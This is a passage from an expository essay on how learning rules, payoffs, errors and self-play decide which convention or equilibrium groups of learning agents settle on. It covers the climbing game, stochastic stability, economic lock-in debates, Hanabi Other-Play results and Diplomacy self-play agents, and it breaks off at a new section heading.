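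If agent 2 instead begins as if it had seen A in 30 of 100 exchanges, its belief is still 30%, but each new observation changes that belief less. After four exchanges, agent 1 has counted A in 5 of 14 cases, or 36%, and switches to B. Agent 2's belief has risen only to 33%, so it keeps choosing B. The rewards, initial beliefs and first choices are the same in both cases, but the pair ends on a different protocol because one agent learns more slowly.

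In experiments with people, the outcome also depends on the starting point. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, had people play a game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. They tested whether behaviour would diverge at the dividing line that fictitious play predicts, and groups that started on opposite sides of it ended in different equilibria. Van Huyck and colleagues report striking coordination failures that grew out of "small historical accidents". The result is stronger evidence for a threshold than for fictitious play in particular, because other rules that respond to experience can put a dividing line in much the same place.

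### The climbing game

In the protocol game, learners that start out choosing at random usually find the better equilibrium. With a third action, as in the penalty game, random exploration can steer them away from it. The standard example of how learning then proceeds comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, who studied pairs of Q-learners with a common reward. In an easy test with two conventions worth 10 each, the pairs reached each convention in about half of the trials. The climbing game is harder:

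| | Column agent plays 1 | Column agent plays 2 | Column agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents would do best with the payoff of 11 in the top left corner. Early in learning, however, each agent chooses more or less at random. The row agent then averages −6.33 from action 1, −5.67 from action 2 and 1.67 from action 3, while the column agent averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Action 3 has the highest average for both, so they both choose it and begin to receive 5.

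The row agent now switches to action 2, which raises the payoff to 6 while its partner plays action 3. The column agent's best response is also action 2, which raises the payoff to 7. The climb ends there, because an agent that tried action 1 alone would give the pair a payoff of −30. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same path and calls this kind of failure relative overgeneralisation. It occurs when the actions of an inferior equilibrium have a higher average payoff against an arbitrary partner than those of the best equilibrium.

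How far the pair climbs depends on how much the agents still explore. Suppose each agent acts at random with probability e and otherwise takes its favourite action. While the column agent favours action 3, the row agent expects a payoff of 6 − 11.67e from action 2 and 5 − 3.33e from action 3, so it switches from action 3 to action 2 only once e is below 0.12. The column agent then makes the same switch only once e is below about 0.08. If both kept exploring at a rate of 0.10, the row agent would stay on action 2 and the column agent on action 3. That outcome would be stable under their learning rule, although it is not an equilibrium of the game in the table.

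*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports learners that stopped even earlier. It tested two actor-critic methods, which improve a policy using a learned estimate of its value, over 50 runs each. With both methods, the two agents ended on action 3. One method gave each agent its own estimate and the other used an estimate based on both agents' information, but on average the two methods push the policies in the same direction. Claus and Boutilier had found something similar when they compared ordinary Q-learners with learners that observed their partner's actions and tracked the value of each combination of actions. The extra information made little difference because the agents that had it still chose the action with the best average value against what they expected their partner to do.

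The problem persists despite better algorithms. *QSIM* (2026) still uses a version of the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at its safer outcomes.

### Payoffs that a settled population never receives

In the climbing game, no pair of fixed actions that includes action 3 is an equilibrium, yet action 3 leads the learners towards the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 and away from the one with a payoff of 11. The penalty of −30 also affects which equilibrium they reach, although they almost never receive it once they have settled on either one.

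Claus and Boutilier varied such a penalty in a version of the penalty game with two good pairs of actions worth 10 each and a cautious pair worth 2. The penalty k applies when the players choose different good actions. Against a partner who acts at random, the cautious action has the higher expected payoff whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, the learners were almost certain to settle on the pair worth 2. As the penalty shrank towards zero, they became more likely to reach one of the pairs worth 10.

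Peysakhovich and Lerer obtained a similar result with the stag hunt. Each agent received 2 if both hunted, 1 if it foraged, whatever its partner did, and g if it hunted alone. The researchers varied g. An agent should hunt only if its partner hunts with a probability above (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is 0.5 when g is 0 and about 0.83 when g is −4. The researchers trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probability of each action in the direction that raises expected reward. Whether the pairs learned to hunt depended on g, although no agent receives g in either equilibrium.

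In richer environments, basins also depend on what agents are likely to find by chance. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a stag hunt on a small grid, where both agents had to step on the stag at the same time to catch it. When the stag ran away from them, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to land on it together by accident. In another game, plants were worth more if both agents left them to ripen. Changing how long plants stayed unripe changed how much an agent earned by moving at random, and so what it learned to do next, even though the payoffs of both equilibria stayed the same.

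These results can mislead designers who compare only the outcomes they expect. They may check that all-A is worth more than all-B but not consider what an agent earns while the population is still disorganised. The reward for a failed exchange then helps decide the outcome, although the designers did not choose that reward for this purpose.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mainly proposed making an agent value its partner's reward as well as its own. In their two-player stag hunt, doing this for just one agent helped almost as much as doing it for both. But this changes the agent's objective, so it does not show what a learning rule can do while the objective stays fixed.

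### Different learning rules under the same rewards

An optimistic learner can solve the climbing game without any change to the rewards. Each agent records the highest reward that each action has ever produced and ignores the rest. After enough exploration, the row agent has recorded 11 for action 1, 7 for action 2 and 5 for action 3. The column agent has recorded 11, 7 and 6. Both choose action 1 and receive 11. The rule works here because the low rewards resulted from the partner's choices and will stop once the partner learns. If an action produced a high reward only occasionally and by luck, the same rule would overrate it.

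Gentler versions ignore low rewards only early in training, or let low rewards lower an estimate more slowly than high rewards raise it. Garrido-Merchán argues that such methods are best understood as ways to select an equilibrium, not as improvements in learning. He notes that without them, independent learners that explore tend to end in the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions.

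Even a routine setting can change the outcome. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. Each agent therefore has four possible strategies, including always defecting and a one-round version of grim trigger. An agent keeps its strategy fixed for a batch of rounds while it estimates how well each action does. It then moves the values that guide its behaviour a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates. It adopts the estimates fully when α = 1 and changes gradually when α is small.

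The equilibria depend on the payoffs, on how much agents value the future and on how often they explore, but not on α. Under the range of conditions that Martucci and colleagues study, there are two equilibria, one in which both agents play grim trigger and one in which both always defect. When α is 1, a randomly chosen start leads to cooperation with probability 1/4. For every α below 1, they prove that this probability lies between 1/16 and 3/4, though it need not reach either bound in any particular setting. Outside that range of conditions, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, so α cannot affect which equilibrium is selected.

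The effect is easiest to see when one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each agent's best response is then the strategy that the other is using. If both switched at once they would trade places, so the result depends on which agent switches alone first. At α = 1, each equilibrium is equally likely. When α is small, an agent switches only when the estimated advantage of its current action has shrunk to zero, which happens sooner if the new estimates strongly favour the other action. For randomly chosen initial values, the pair ends in cooperation with probability 3/4 if the new estimates favour cooperating for the defector twice as strongly as they favour defecting for its partner. If they favour it half as strongly, the probability is 1/4.

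Small steps therefore make the equilibrium with the stronger pull more likely, and the payoffs determine which one that is. Martucci and colleagues give a formula for agents that are very patient and rarely explore. If mutual cooperation pays 0.8 and mutual defection 0.5, with 1 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, small steps raise the chance of cooperation from 25% to between 34% and 69%. With other settings, they make defection more likely. The simulations, with 2,000 runs per combination of settings, agreed well with the theory for small steps, and the theory was often still informative for intermediate ones. Martucci and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same dilemma in which the noise from learning on limited data roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation.

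A more elaborate learning rule can be designed to steer agents towards the better equilibrium. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, trained pairs of agents on the stag hunt from a grid of 441 starting points, with 21 initial hunting probabilities for each agent. Ordinary policy gradient led to joint hunting from 27.0% of these points, while Meta-MAPG, in which an agent also calculates how its present behaviour will affect later learning, did so from 42.6%. The additional successes were mostly along the edge of the region where ordinary policy gradient already succeeded, where a small early change of direction can change the outcome.

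Shcherbinin and colleagues ran the method's components separately, with 100 seeds each, to find out which part mattered. In the stag hunt, agents that took account only of their own future learning did no better than ordinary policy gradient, at 27%, while agents that took account only of their partner's learning reached 42%. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap slightly, but the gap was clearer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, at 8% against 32%. Larger updates do not explain the gain in the stag hunt, because ordinary policy gradient stayed at 27.2% when the researchers enlarged its steps to match.

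The method did not clearly carry over to neural networks. In Overcooked, a cooking game where two agents must cooperate to deliver soup, the typical run scored zero under every method. Agents that anticipated only their partner's learning had the highest average score, but almost all of it came from one run out of 25. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in mutual defection.

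An engineer who changes the step size or the training algorithm may change which equilibrium a population reaches, even if the agents' rewards and the conditions they meet stay the same. The engineer might not expect such a change to affect what the agents do after training.

### Learning that never settles

All of this assumes that learning settles, but it may not. Suppose an eavesdropper is rewarded for using the same protocol as a sender, and the sender is rewarded for using a different one from the eavesdropper. If both use protocol A, the sender switches to B. The eavesdropper follows, the sender returns to A, and the eavesdropper follows again. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so agents that keep switching to their best response never settle.

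In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) survey learning in markets and find that it can converge, cycle or become chaotic. They warn that when agents adjust without considering one another's payoffs, no learning method can be expected to reach an equilibrium in every game. The convergence proof by Martucci and colleagues accordingly covers only games in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any combination of strategies by switching one at a time to a best response, so it does not apply to the eavesdropping game.

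Zhang and colleagues found cycles in the snowdrift game, where the replicator equation predicts a steady mixture of cooperation and defection because an agent does better by doing the opposite of its opponent. In their Q-learning populations, cooperation rose sharply, fell back to about the predicted level, stayed there for a while and then rose again. The length and height of these waves depended on the learning rate, the exploration rate and the weight that agents gave to future rewards.

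Cycles can look like equilibrium selection. If an engineer stops one run when cooperation is at a peak and another when it is at a low point, the two populations appear to have settled on different conventions, even though both are going through the same cycle. An engineer who watched for longer would see the behaviour change without any new agents or conditions.

### Basins that are too large to map

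Shcherbinin and colleagues could map the basins of the stag hunt because each agent's policy was a single number. If the agents' policies had ten numbers in total instead of two, an equally fine grid would need about 17 trillion starting points, and modern neural network policies have millions of parameters or more. Martucci and colleagues had to simplify even the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If agents remember who did what in the last round, the game has 256 combinations of strategies, too many for their analysis.

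For larger systems, researchers can only train from a sample of starting points and count where the runs end. The count estimates how often each outcome occurs under the initialisation and algorithm they used, which is often what an engineer needs to know. It gives little information about where the boundaries lie or how close a particular run came to one. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. An outcome that occurs in 1 run out of 100, for example, has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 runs. The design of the network may shift the boundaries too, since it makes some policies easier to learn than others. Peysakhovich and Lerer considered this as important as payoffs away from equilibrium, but did not study it.

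## Why a population stays where it settled, and what moves it

When everyone uses B, an agent that switches to A on its own gains nothing, so it soon goes back to B. The population can still leave all-B if enough agents use A at the same time, either by accident or because something outside the population pushes them to.

### Random errors

Suppose ten agents play the protocol game in rounds. Each agent chooses the protocol that does better against the shares of A and B among all ten agents in the last round, but with probability 0.01 it uses the other protocol by mistake. A is the better choice when its share is above 0.375, so agents using B will switch to A if four agents used A in the last round, but not if only three did.

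If everyone is on B, the population returns to B unless at least four agents err in the same round. There are 210 ways to pick four agents out of ten, so the probability of exactly four errors in a round is 210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶. Adding the much smaller probabilities of five or more gives about 0.000002, or an average wait of about 500,000 rounds. To leave all-A, the number of agents on A must fall from ten to three. This requires seven errors in one round, which takes about 860 billion rounds on average.

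Over a long enough run, the population therefore spends almost all its time on A, wherever it started. For a small error probability ε, the share of time on B is about 0.57ε³, which is less than one round in a million when ε is 0.01. Economists call an outcome stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink towards zero as the error probability does. Here only all-A is stochastically stable.

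*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) introduced this kind of analysis for populations that adjust towards whatever is currently successful but also make random changes, called mutations. Peyton Young published a related model the same year, in which players see only a sample of past play. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey, explains that in games with two actions both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it takes fewer mutations to reach than to leave. In the version of the protocol game with the archive fallback, that equilibrium is all-B, so the long-run outcome is the one worth 6. With ten agents, it takes seven mutations from all-B to make A strictly better, but only five from all-A to make B strictly better.

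The result depends on how errors occur. Weidenholzer describes the economists Bergin and Lipman's objection that agents may err more often in some situations than in others. In the fallback game, suppose agents err with probability 0.01 when the population is on B but only 0.0001 when it is on A and they are earning 10. Five errors at the lower rate are as unlikely as ten at the higher one, so all-A becomes harder to leave than all-B.

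Kim and Wong showed, in another result that Weidenholzer discusses, that adding an action no agent would choose deliberately can reverse the prediction. For example, the fallback game could have a third action that always earns its user −200, and gives a partner −100 if the partner plays B and 0 if the partner plays A. If one agent in an all-B population of ten takes this action by mistake, B's average payoff drops to −4.6 while A's is 0, and everyone switches to A. Without the third action, that switch took seven mistakes. The same single mistake would not move an all-A population.

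In reinforcement learning, exploration has the same role as error. Martucci and colleagues note that engineers often let agents keep exploring so that they can adapt to change, and cite research in which continued experimentation determines how often each equilibrium occurs in the long run. In the original game with ten agents, raising the exploration rate from 1% to 5% cuts the average time to leave all-B from 500,000 rounds to about 970. Lowering it to 0.1%, as an engineer might towards the end of training, raises the average to almost 5 billion rounds, and if exploration stops altogether, the population never leaves.

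### Population size and neighbours

A long-run prediction is of little use if the population takes too long to get there. At an error rate of 0.01, a company that runs its ten agents for 10,000 rounds has only a 2% chance of seeing them leave all-B. With 20 agents, leaving requires eight errors in the same round, which takes about 88 billion rounds on average. With 100 agents, it requires 38 errors, and the average number of rounds has 49 digits.

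Slow learning has much the same effect as a large population. If the ten agents responded to the average of the last ten rounds instead of only the last round, they would switch only after 38 errors among 100 choices. Many practical learners average over far longer periods, so the simple model probably understates how long they would stay where they settled.

These waits apply when every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines play in large populations of this kind. When players meet only a small set of neighbours, the long-run forces can affect play much sooner.

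We can see why in a ring where each agent responds only to its two neighbours. A is risk-dominant in the original game, so an agent with one neighbour on each protocol chooses A. If two adjacent agents switch to A by mistake, each gives the other a reason to stay on A. The agents next to them now have one neighbour on A, so they switch too, and A spreads around the ring in both directions.

At an error rate of 0.01, two neighbours in a ring of ten err in the same round about once every 1,000 rounds. A ring of 100 has ten times as many adjacent pairs, so this happens about once every 100 rounds, and A then takes another 49 rounds to reach everyone. The number of errors needed to reach all-A no longer grows with the population. Leaving all-A is much harder because B cannot spread from a small cluster. According to Weidenholzer's analysis, at least half the ring would have to err.

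Local interaction favours the risk-dominant protocol, whether or not it is the better one. With the archive fallback, B is risk-dominant, so B spreads. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with people. Subjects repeatedly played a three-player game in which one equilibrium was payoff-dominant and another risk-dominant. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

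Agents that can choose their partners may escape the risk-dominant convention. Weidenholzer reviews models in which players choose both a location and an action. Players using the risk-dominant action no longer convert their neighbours, because those neighbours move to a place where people use the better action. If some players cannot move, both conventions can coexist.

### Push and release

A company can move its population to A without waiting for errors by paying each agent a bonus for using A. If nobody else uses A, an agent earns only the bonus from A and 6 from B, so any bonus above 6 makes A the better choice even then. If the agents choose best responses, they all switch in the next round. The company can then stop paying, because an agent that returns to B alone would lose 10.

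Agents that adjust gradually need the bonus for longer. Suppose 5 of 100 agents start on A and each protocol's share grows in proportion to its payoff, as in the earlier calculation for populations starting at 37 and 38. With a bonus of 7, A's share reaches 27% after five rounds and 45% after six. The threshold is 37.5%, so the population returns to B if the company stops the bonus after the fifth round, but A keeps spreading without it if the company waits until after the sixth.

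A smaller bonus can work when combined with errors. A bonus of 3 lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.1875, so in the population of ten, two errors are enough instead of four, and the average wait to leave all-B falls from 500,000 rounds to about 230. A large enough committed minority, meaning agents that use A whatever the others do, can also move a population over the threshold.

A population shows hysteresis when its behaviour depends on past pressure as well as present conditions. In the protocol game, all-B is stable for any bonus below 6. All-A is stable even if the company charges agents for using A, as long as the charge is below 10. Between those limits, an engineer cannot tell from the current bonus or charge alone which protocol the population uses.

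A population with only one stable outcome, by contrast, returns to it after a temporary push. In the game described earlier, where two agents share a data line, each agent sends 4 units at the only equilibrium. A bonus of 1 per unit would move this equilibrium without adding another, and a bonus of 3 per unit moves it to 5 units each. When that bonus ends, each agent's best response to 5 is 3.5, its best response to 3.5 is 4.25, and the amounts converge on 4 again. Applying a push and then removing it can therefore help to diagnose equilibrium selection.

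In the United States, retirement at 65 outlasted the incentive for it. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, explains that the social security system originally encouraged people to retire at that age. In the early 1960s the law changed so that expected benefits were essentially the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, yet retirements continued to peak at 65 until well into the 1990s. Young thinks that 65 had come to seem the "normal" age and served as a rule of thumb. People may also have wanted to retire when their friends did. Since either motive could have kept the peak at 65, the case is clearer evidence of persistence than of a coordination game.

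Young finds that norms typically change little for long periods, then shift quickly once the number of people who have abandoned them passes a threshold. Foot binding in China lasted for centuries, then almost disappeared within a generation. A population near the threshold can therefore look as settled as one far from it.

### Lock-in and its critics

Economists have argued for decades about whether a society can get stuck with an inferior arrangement because of its history. In a model that W. Brian Arthur published in 1989, people choose one after another between two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose each person gains 5 from the technology they personally prefer and 1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. Once technology A leads by more than 5 adopters, even people who prefer B gain more from A, so everyone after that chooses A. If each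 new person is equally likely to prefer A or B, one technology takes over after an average of 36 adopters, and the order in which people arrive determines which one.

Paul David's best-known example, from 1985, was the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that it had survived because typists and manufacturers had adapted to one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia article on economic history, lists his three conditions for this kind of persistence. The system must need compatible parts, a shared technique must become more valuable as more people use it, and investments must be hard to reverse. Railway gauges meet all three, since trains need to cross from one company's track to another's and rebuilding track is expensive. A railway that wants to change its gauge also has to persuade its neighbours to do the same.

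The protocol game meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a software agent can change protocol without rebuilding anything. All-B lasts there only because the agents would have to switch together.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, object that such traps are rarely costly mistakes. They distinguish three claims about path dependence. The first is that history matters, though it may make nobody worse off. The second is that a choice may look poor in hindsight, although nobody could have known better. Both situations are common. The third is that people end up with an inferior outcome they could have recognised and avoided, which they argue requires "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions" about the economy. If all-A is worth 4 units more per exchange, somebody can usually profit by organising the switch, perhaps by paying early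 adopters as the company did with its bonus. If the switch would cost more than it gains, staying on B is not a mistake.

In a survey three years later, Margolis and Liebowitz concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but added that less was known outside markets. Their criticism is a persuasive warning against assuming that an outcome is wasteful just because it persists. It does not show that history has no effect, since they describe two of their three forms of path dependence as common.

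David connects path dependence with non-ergodicity in his reply to critics, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. A process is non-ergodic if its history affects its behaviour however long it runs. By that strict standard, ten agents that never stop making errors are not path dependent, because their starting point eventually stops affecting their behaviour. With 100 agents that all meet one another, that takes far too long to matter to any engineer.

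Some research suggests that history matters less when people look ahead. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, model people who interact with the generations before and after them. In the model, history completely determines whether a society has a norm of high or low cooperation when people look mainly to the past, but not when they are more forward-looking.

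A population may stay where it settled even when its members know that a better outcome exists. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes laboratory societies whose members came to prefer a new norm and had public information about how preferences changed. The groups still easily became stuck, because people felt pressure to conform and based their expectations on past behaviour. This is evidence against relying on shared knowledge alone, though Margolis and Liebowitz also count on someone being able to profit from arranging the change.

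### Can learning agents arrange a switch?

Simple reinforcement learners meet almost none of the conditions in that objection. An agent in the all-B population has learned that A earns close to 0 against its present partners, but it has no estimate of what A would earn if they all changed. It cannot propose a date for switching or pay its partners to join it. Young considers it plausible that people in large groups choose short-sighted best responses, since one person can seldom influence the whole group, but notes that a prominent person in a small group sometimes can. Ordinary Q-learners do not plan such influence even in a group of two.

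The company that owns the agents is in a much better position to make the switch. It receives the whole gain and can change every agent's protocol in one software update, so all-B should not last long once the company knows that all-A is worth 10. The objection of Margolis and Liebowitz is strong in this case. But engineers who see every exchange working have no obvious reason to look for an alternative. The loss then resembles the kind that people regret in hindsight, and it can continue for as long as nobody measures what all-A would be worth.

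Separate owners have a problem closer to the railways', because any owner that switches alone loses its exchanges with the rest. The owners can negotiate, though they may disagree about which protocol to adopt, and a platform can set a common standard or pay for the transition. Agents that can communicate and plan might also arrange a switch themselves, if their owners allow it.

People can make the move harder even when the software is easy to change. Trivedi and colleagues note that infrastructure and habits, among other things, can hold a society in a worse equilibrium, and that developers can update an AI system in days while organisations and laws may need months or years to adapt. If staff have built their routines around what all-B can deliver, the company has to change those routines too.

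## Self-play teams whose conventions fail with strangers

The clash between separately learned conventions is clearest in teams trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing repeatedly with copies of itself. All members of such a team share one reward, the team's actual score, so a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly cannot explain why the team's conventions fail with strangers.

Self-play became popular through two-player games such as chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the agent learned. But in cooperative games, an agent can count on the equilibrium payoff only with the partners it trained with, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*.

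### Sides of the road and private languages

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to drive around a small grid. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The rewards did not favour either side of the road. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. When an agent was moved into a group from another run, it did well if both groups used the same side, and worse if they did not.

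In a second game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and had to direct a listener there using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes that give each landmark its own symbol. If all were equally likely, two separately trained pairs would choose the same one only once in 6,840 attempts. Pairs that trained together did well, but a speaker and a listener from different runs did poorly.

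### Hanabi

In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs and compare the pairs' average score with that of agents playing with their own training partners. A large gap means the agents rely on something particular to those partners.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one per colour, in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Because each hint uses up a turn, players score better if they also agree on hidden meanings for hints.

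The researchers trained 12 agents with SAD, then the best available method for Hanabi. They used four network designs with three random seeds each, and every pair of agents played 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with one another. None coordinated with any of the others, even when only the seed differed. In one mixed pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

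Each original pair was also close to an equilibrium, because the partners share a score that cannot exceed 25, so an agent that changed its strategy alone could gain at most 1.03 points on average. Playing with a stranger lowered the average score by more than 21 points. Hanabi therefore has several nearly stable ways to play well under the same correct reward, and the seed can affect which one a pair learns.

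### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine levers that pay 1, because they earn the full 1 with their own copies. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so agents from two runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever is unique, and two strangers who both choose it earn 0.9. This makes it by far the best choice with a stranger, even though choosing it is the worst of the ten equilibria for a team that trained together.

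Ordinary self-play chooses strategies π₁ and π₂ to maximise the expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers and leaves the tenth in place. Always choosing a particular 1-point lever then scores 1/9 on average, while choosing the tenth still scores 0.9.

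In Hanabi, Other-Play's relabellings are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. At the start of each training game, the program gives each player its own random colour scheme. If one player uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card", the partner may see a green hint, so the convention fails and the agents do not learn it. Other-Play changes the partners an agent meets in training but not how the game awards points.

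The researchers also tested an auxiliary task, in which agents learned to predict whether a card was playable. The average scores were:

| Training method | With own partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An engineer who looked only at the scores with training partners would see four almost identical methods.

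Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A high cross-play score between runs therefore does not ensure that an agent will play well with people, because all the runs may have learned habits that people do not share.

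Other-Play cannot remove every arbitrary convention. Some of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not disrupt that rule, because it is the same for every colour. Other-Play also cannot help in the game where two agents must send the same symbol, 0 or 1. Every strategy scores 0.5 on average when the symbols are swapped at random, so the method provides no basis for choosing one.

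### Learning a group's convention from a few examples

An agent that has to join an existing group can learn that group's convention instead of avoiding conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave each new agent a few examples of how the group's members acted in particular situations. The agent still trained by self-play, but its training objective also favoured strategies that agreed with the examples.

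In the traffic game, 20 examples were enough for the agents to settle on the right side of the road, but agents that only imitated the examples did not learn to drive well. The successful agents learned the convention from the examples and everything else about driving from self-play. In the language game, imitation alone was enough for the speaker, which only had to learn a symbol for each landmark, but failed badly for the listener.

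The method also worked in the grid stag hunt described earlier, where ordinary self-play did not produce joint hunting in any run. The payoff was 1 for a plant and 5 each for a shared stag. The researchers trained a hunting partner by temporarily changing these payoffs, then trained new agents under the original payoffs while giving them examples of hunting. The new agents often learned to hunt, and they received higher payoffs with the hunting partner than two agents trained by ordinary self-play received together.

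Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simpler learning rule, in which two agents take turns switching to a best response. The proof covers games in which an agent benefits more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it. If the agents' initial strategies include the observed actions, the convention's basin of attraction never shrinks, and some observations enlarge it.

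But forcing agents to copy the examples throughout training can create a new equilibrium. Suppose five agents each earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, which wouldn't be stable if the first agent were free to switch. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest using the examples only to set the starting point, or gradually reducing their influence.

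### Diplomacy without human examples

Incompatible conventions can also matter when agents compete. In the "no-press" version of the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe without talking, and all give their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if its order matches the attack exactly. Two players who want to attack a third must therefore coordinate on who attacks and who supports, and either arrangement may be stable.

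*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained by self-play, without any human games. Each test placed one agent among six copies of another. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so an agent that does as well as the others gets about 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, a strong earlier agent that had learned from human games. SearchBot scored 1.1% among six copies of DORA.

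Even if DORA was the stronger player, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained DORA again with a different seed, a single agent from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% with the roles reversed. A difference in strength can't explain why both lone agents did badly, because only one version could be the weaker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs reached different equilibria, in which outsiders cannot compete.

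The researchers also trained an agent that started from networks trained on human games. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. This fits the idea that the starting point determines whose conventions an agent learns. But the agent also kept choosing from moves the human-trained network proposed, so its starting point wasn't the only difference from DORA.

In these seven-player tests, programs trained on human games stood in for people. DORA did play people in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, and beat top players decisively. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) repeats the finding that DORA does poorly among six human-like agents, and instead uses training that keeps an agent's play close to that of people.

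### Language models and the ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested how language models trained on incompatible conventions act together. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which told drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which told them to move left. The two models then acted as drivers on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Another model described the scene, and each driver chose an action such as changing lane. The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs of ordinary GPT-3.5 models.

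The experiment shows that two models can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together. The researchers chose each model's convention and taught it directly, so this is not an example of learning selecting an equilibrium. They also report no test of two models fine-tuned on the same country's rules, so some of the failures could have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the conflict between the rules. Hammond and colleagues describe it as a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving.

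### What low cross-play leaves open

Low cross-play scores show that agents' strategies depend on particular partners, but not that each pair had reached an equilibrium. In the climbing game, suppose one pair has stopped with the row agent on action 2 and the column agent on action 3, which gives a payoff of 6 but is not an equilibrium. In another pair, both agents have reached action 1, for a payoff of 11. Exchanging partners gives payoffs of −30 and 0, so cross-play scores are very low even though the first pair never reached an equilibrium.

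The evidence from Diplomacy leaves this possibility open. Bakhtin and colleagues trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of their two-player agent, and the best of them won about 90% of the time. If the agent had been playing an equilibrium strategy, no opponent could have averaged more than 50% across both sides. The two-player agent was therefore far from equilibrium, even though it beat top human players. The researchers report no such test for the seven-player agent, and their method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with seven players.

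Cross-play scores can help distinguish incompatible conventions from overfitting to individual partners. If agents had only overfitted, those from two left-driving groups should also have trouble with each other. In the traffic game they did not, which suggests two shared conventions. The two problems also need different remedies. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that training an agent against a mixture of partners makes it more robust but does not solve the problem of incompatible conventions. A driver that has practised with both kinds of traffic still needs to find out which side the others will use.

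Self-play rewards success with a copy, so designers who wanted agents that could play with strangers might say they trained for the wrong objective. That is a fair criticism of the training procedure as a whole, but changing Hanabi's scoring rules would not give two strangers a shared understanding of what a red hint means.

### Unfamiliar partners in recent research

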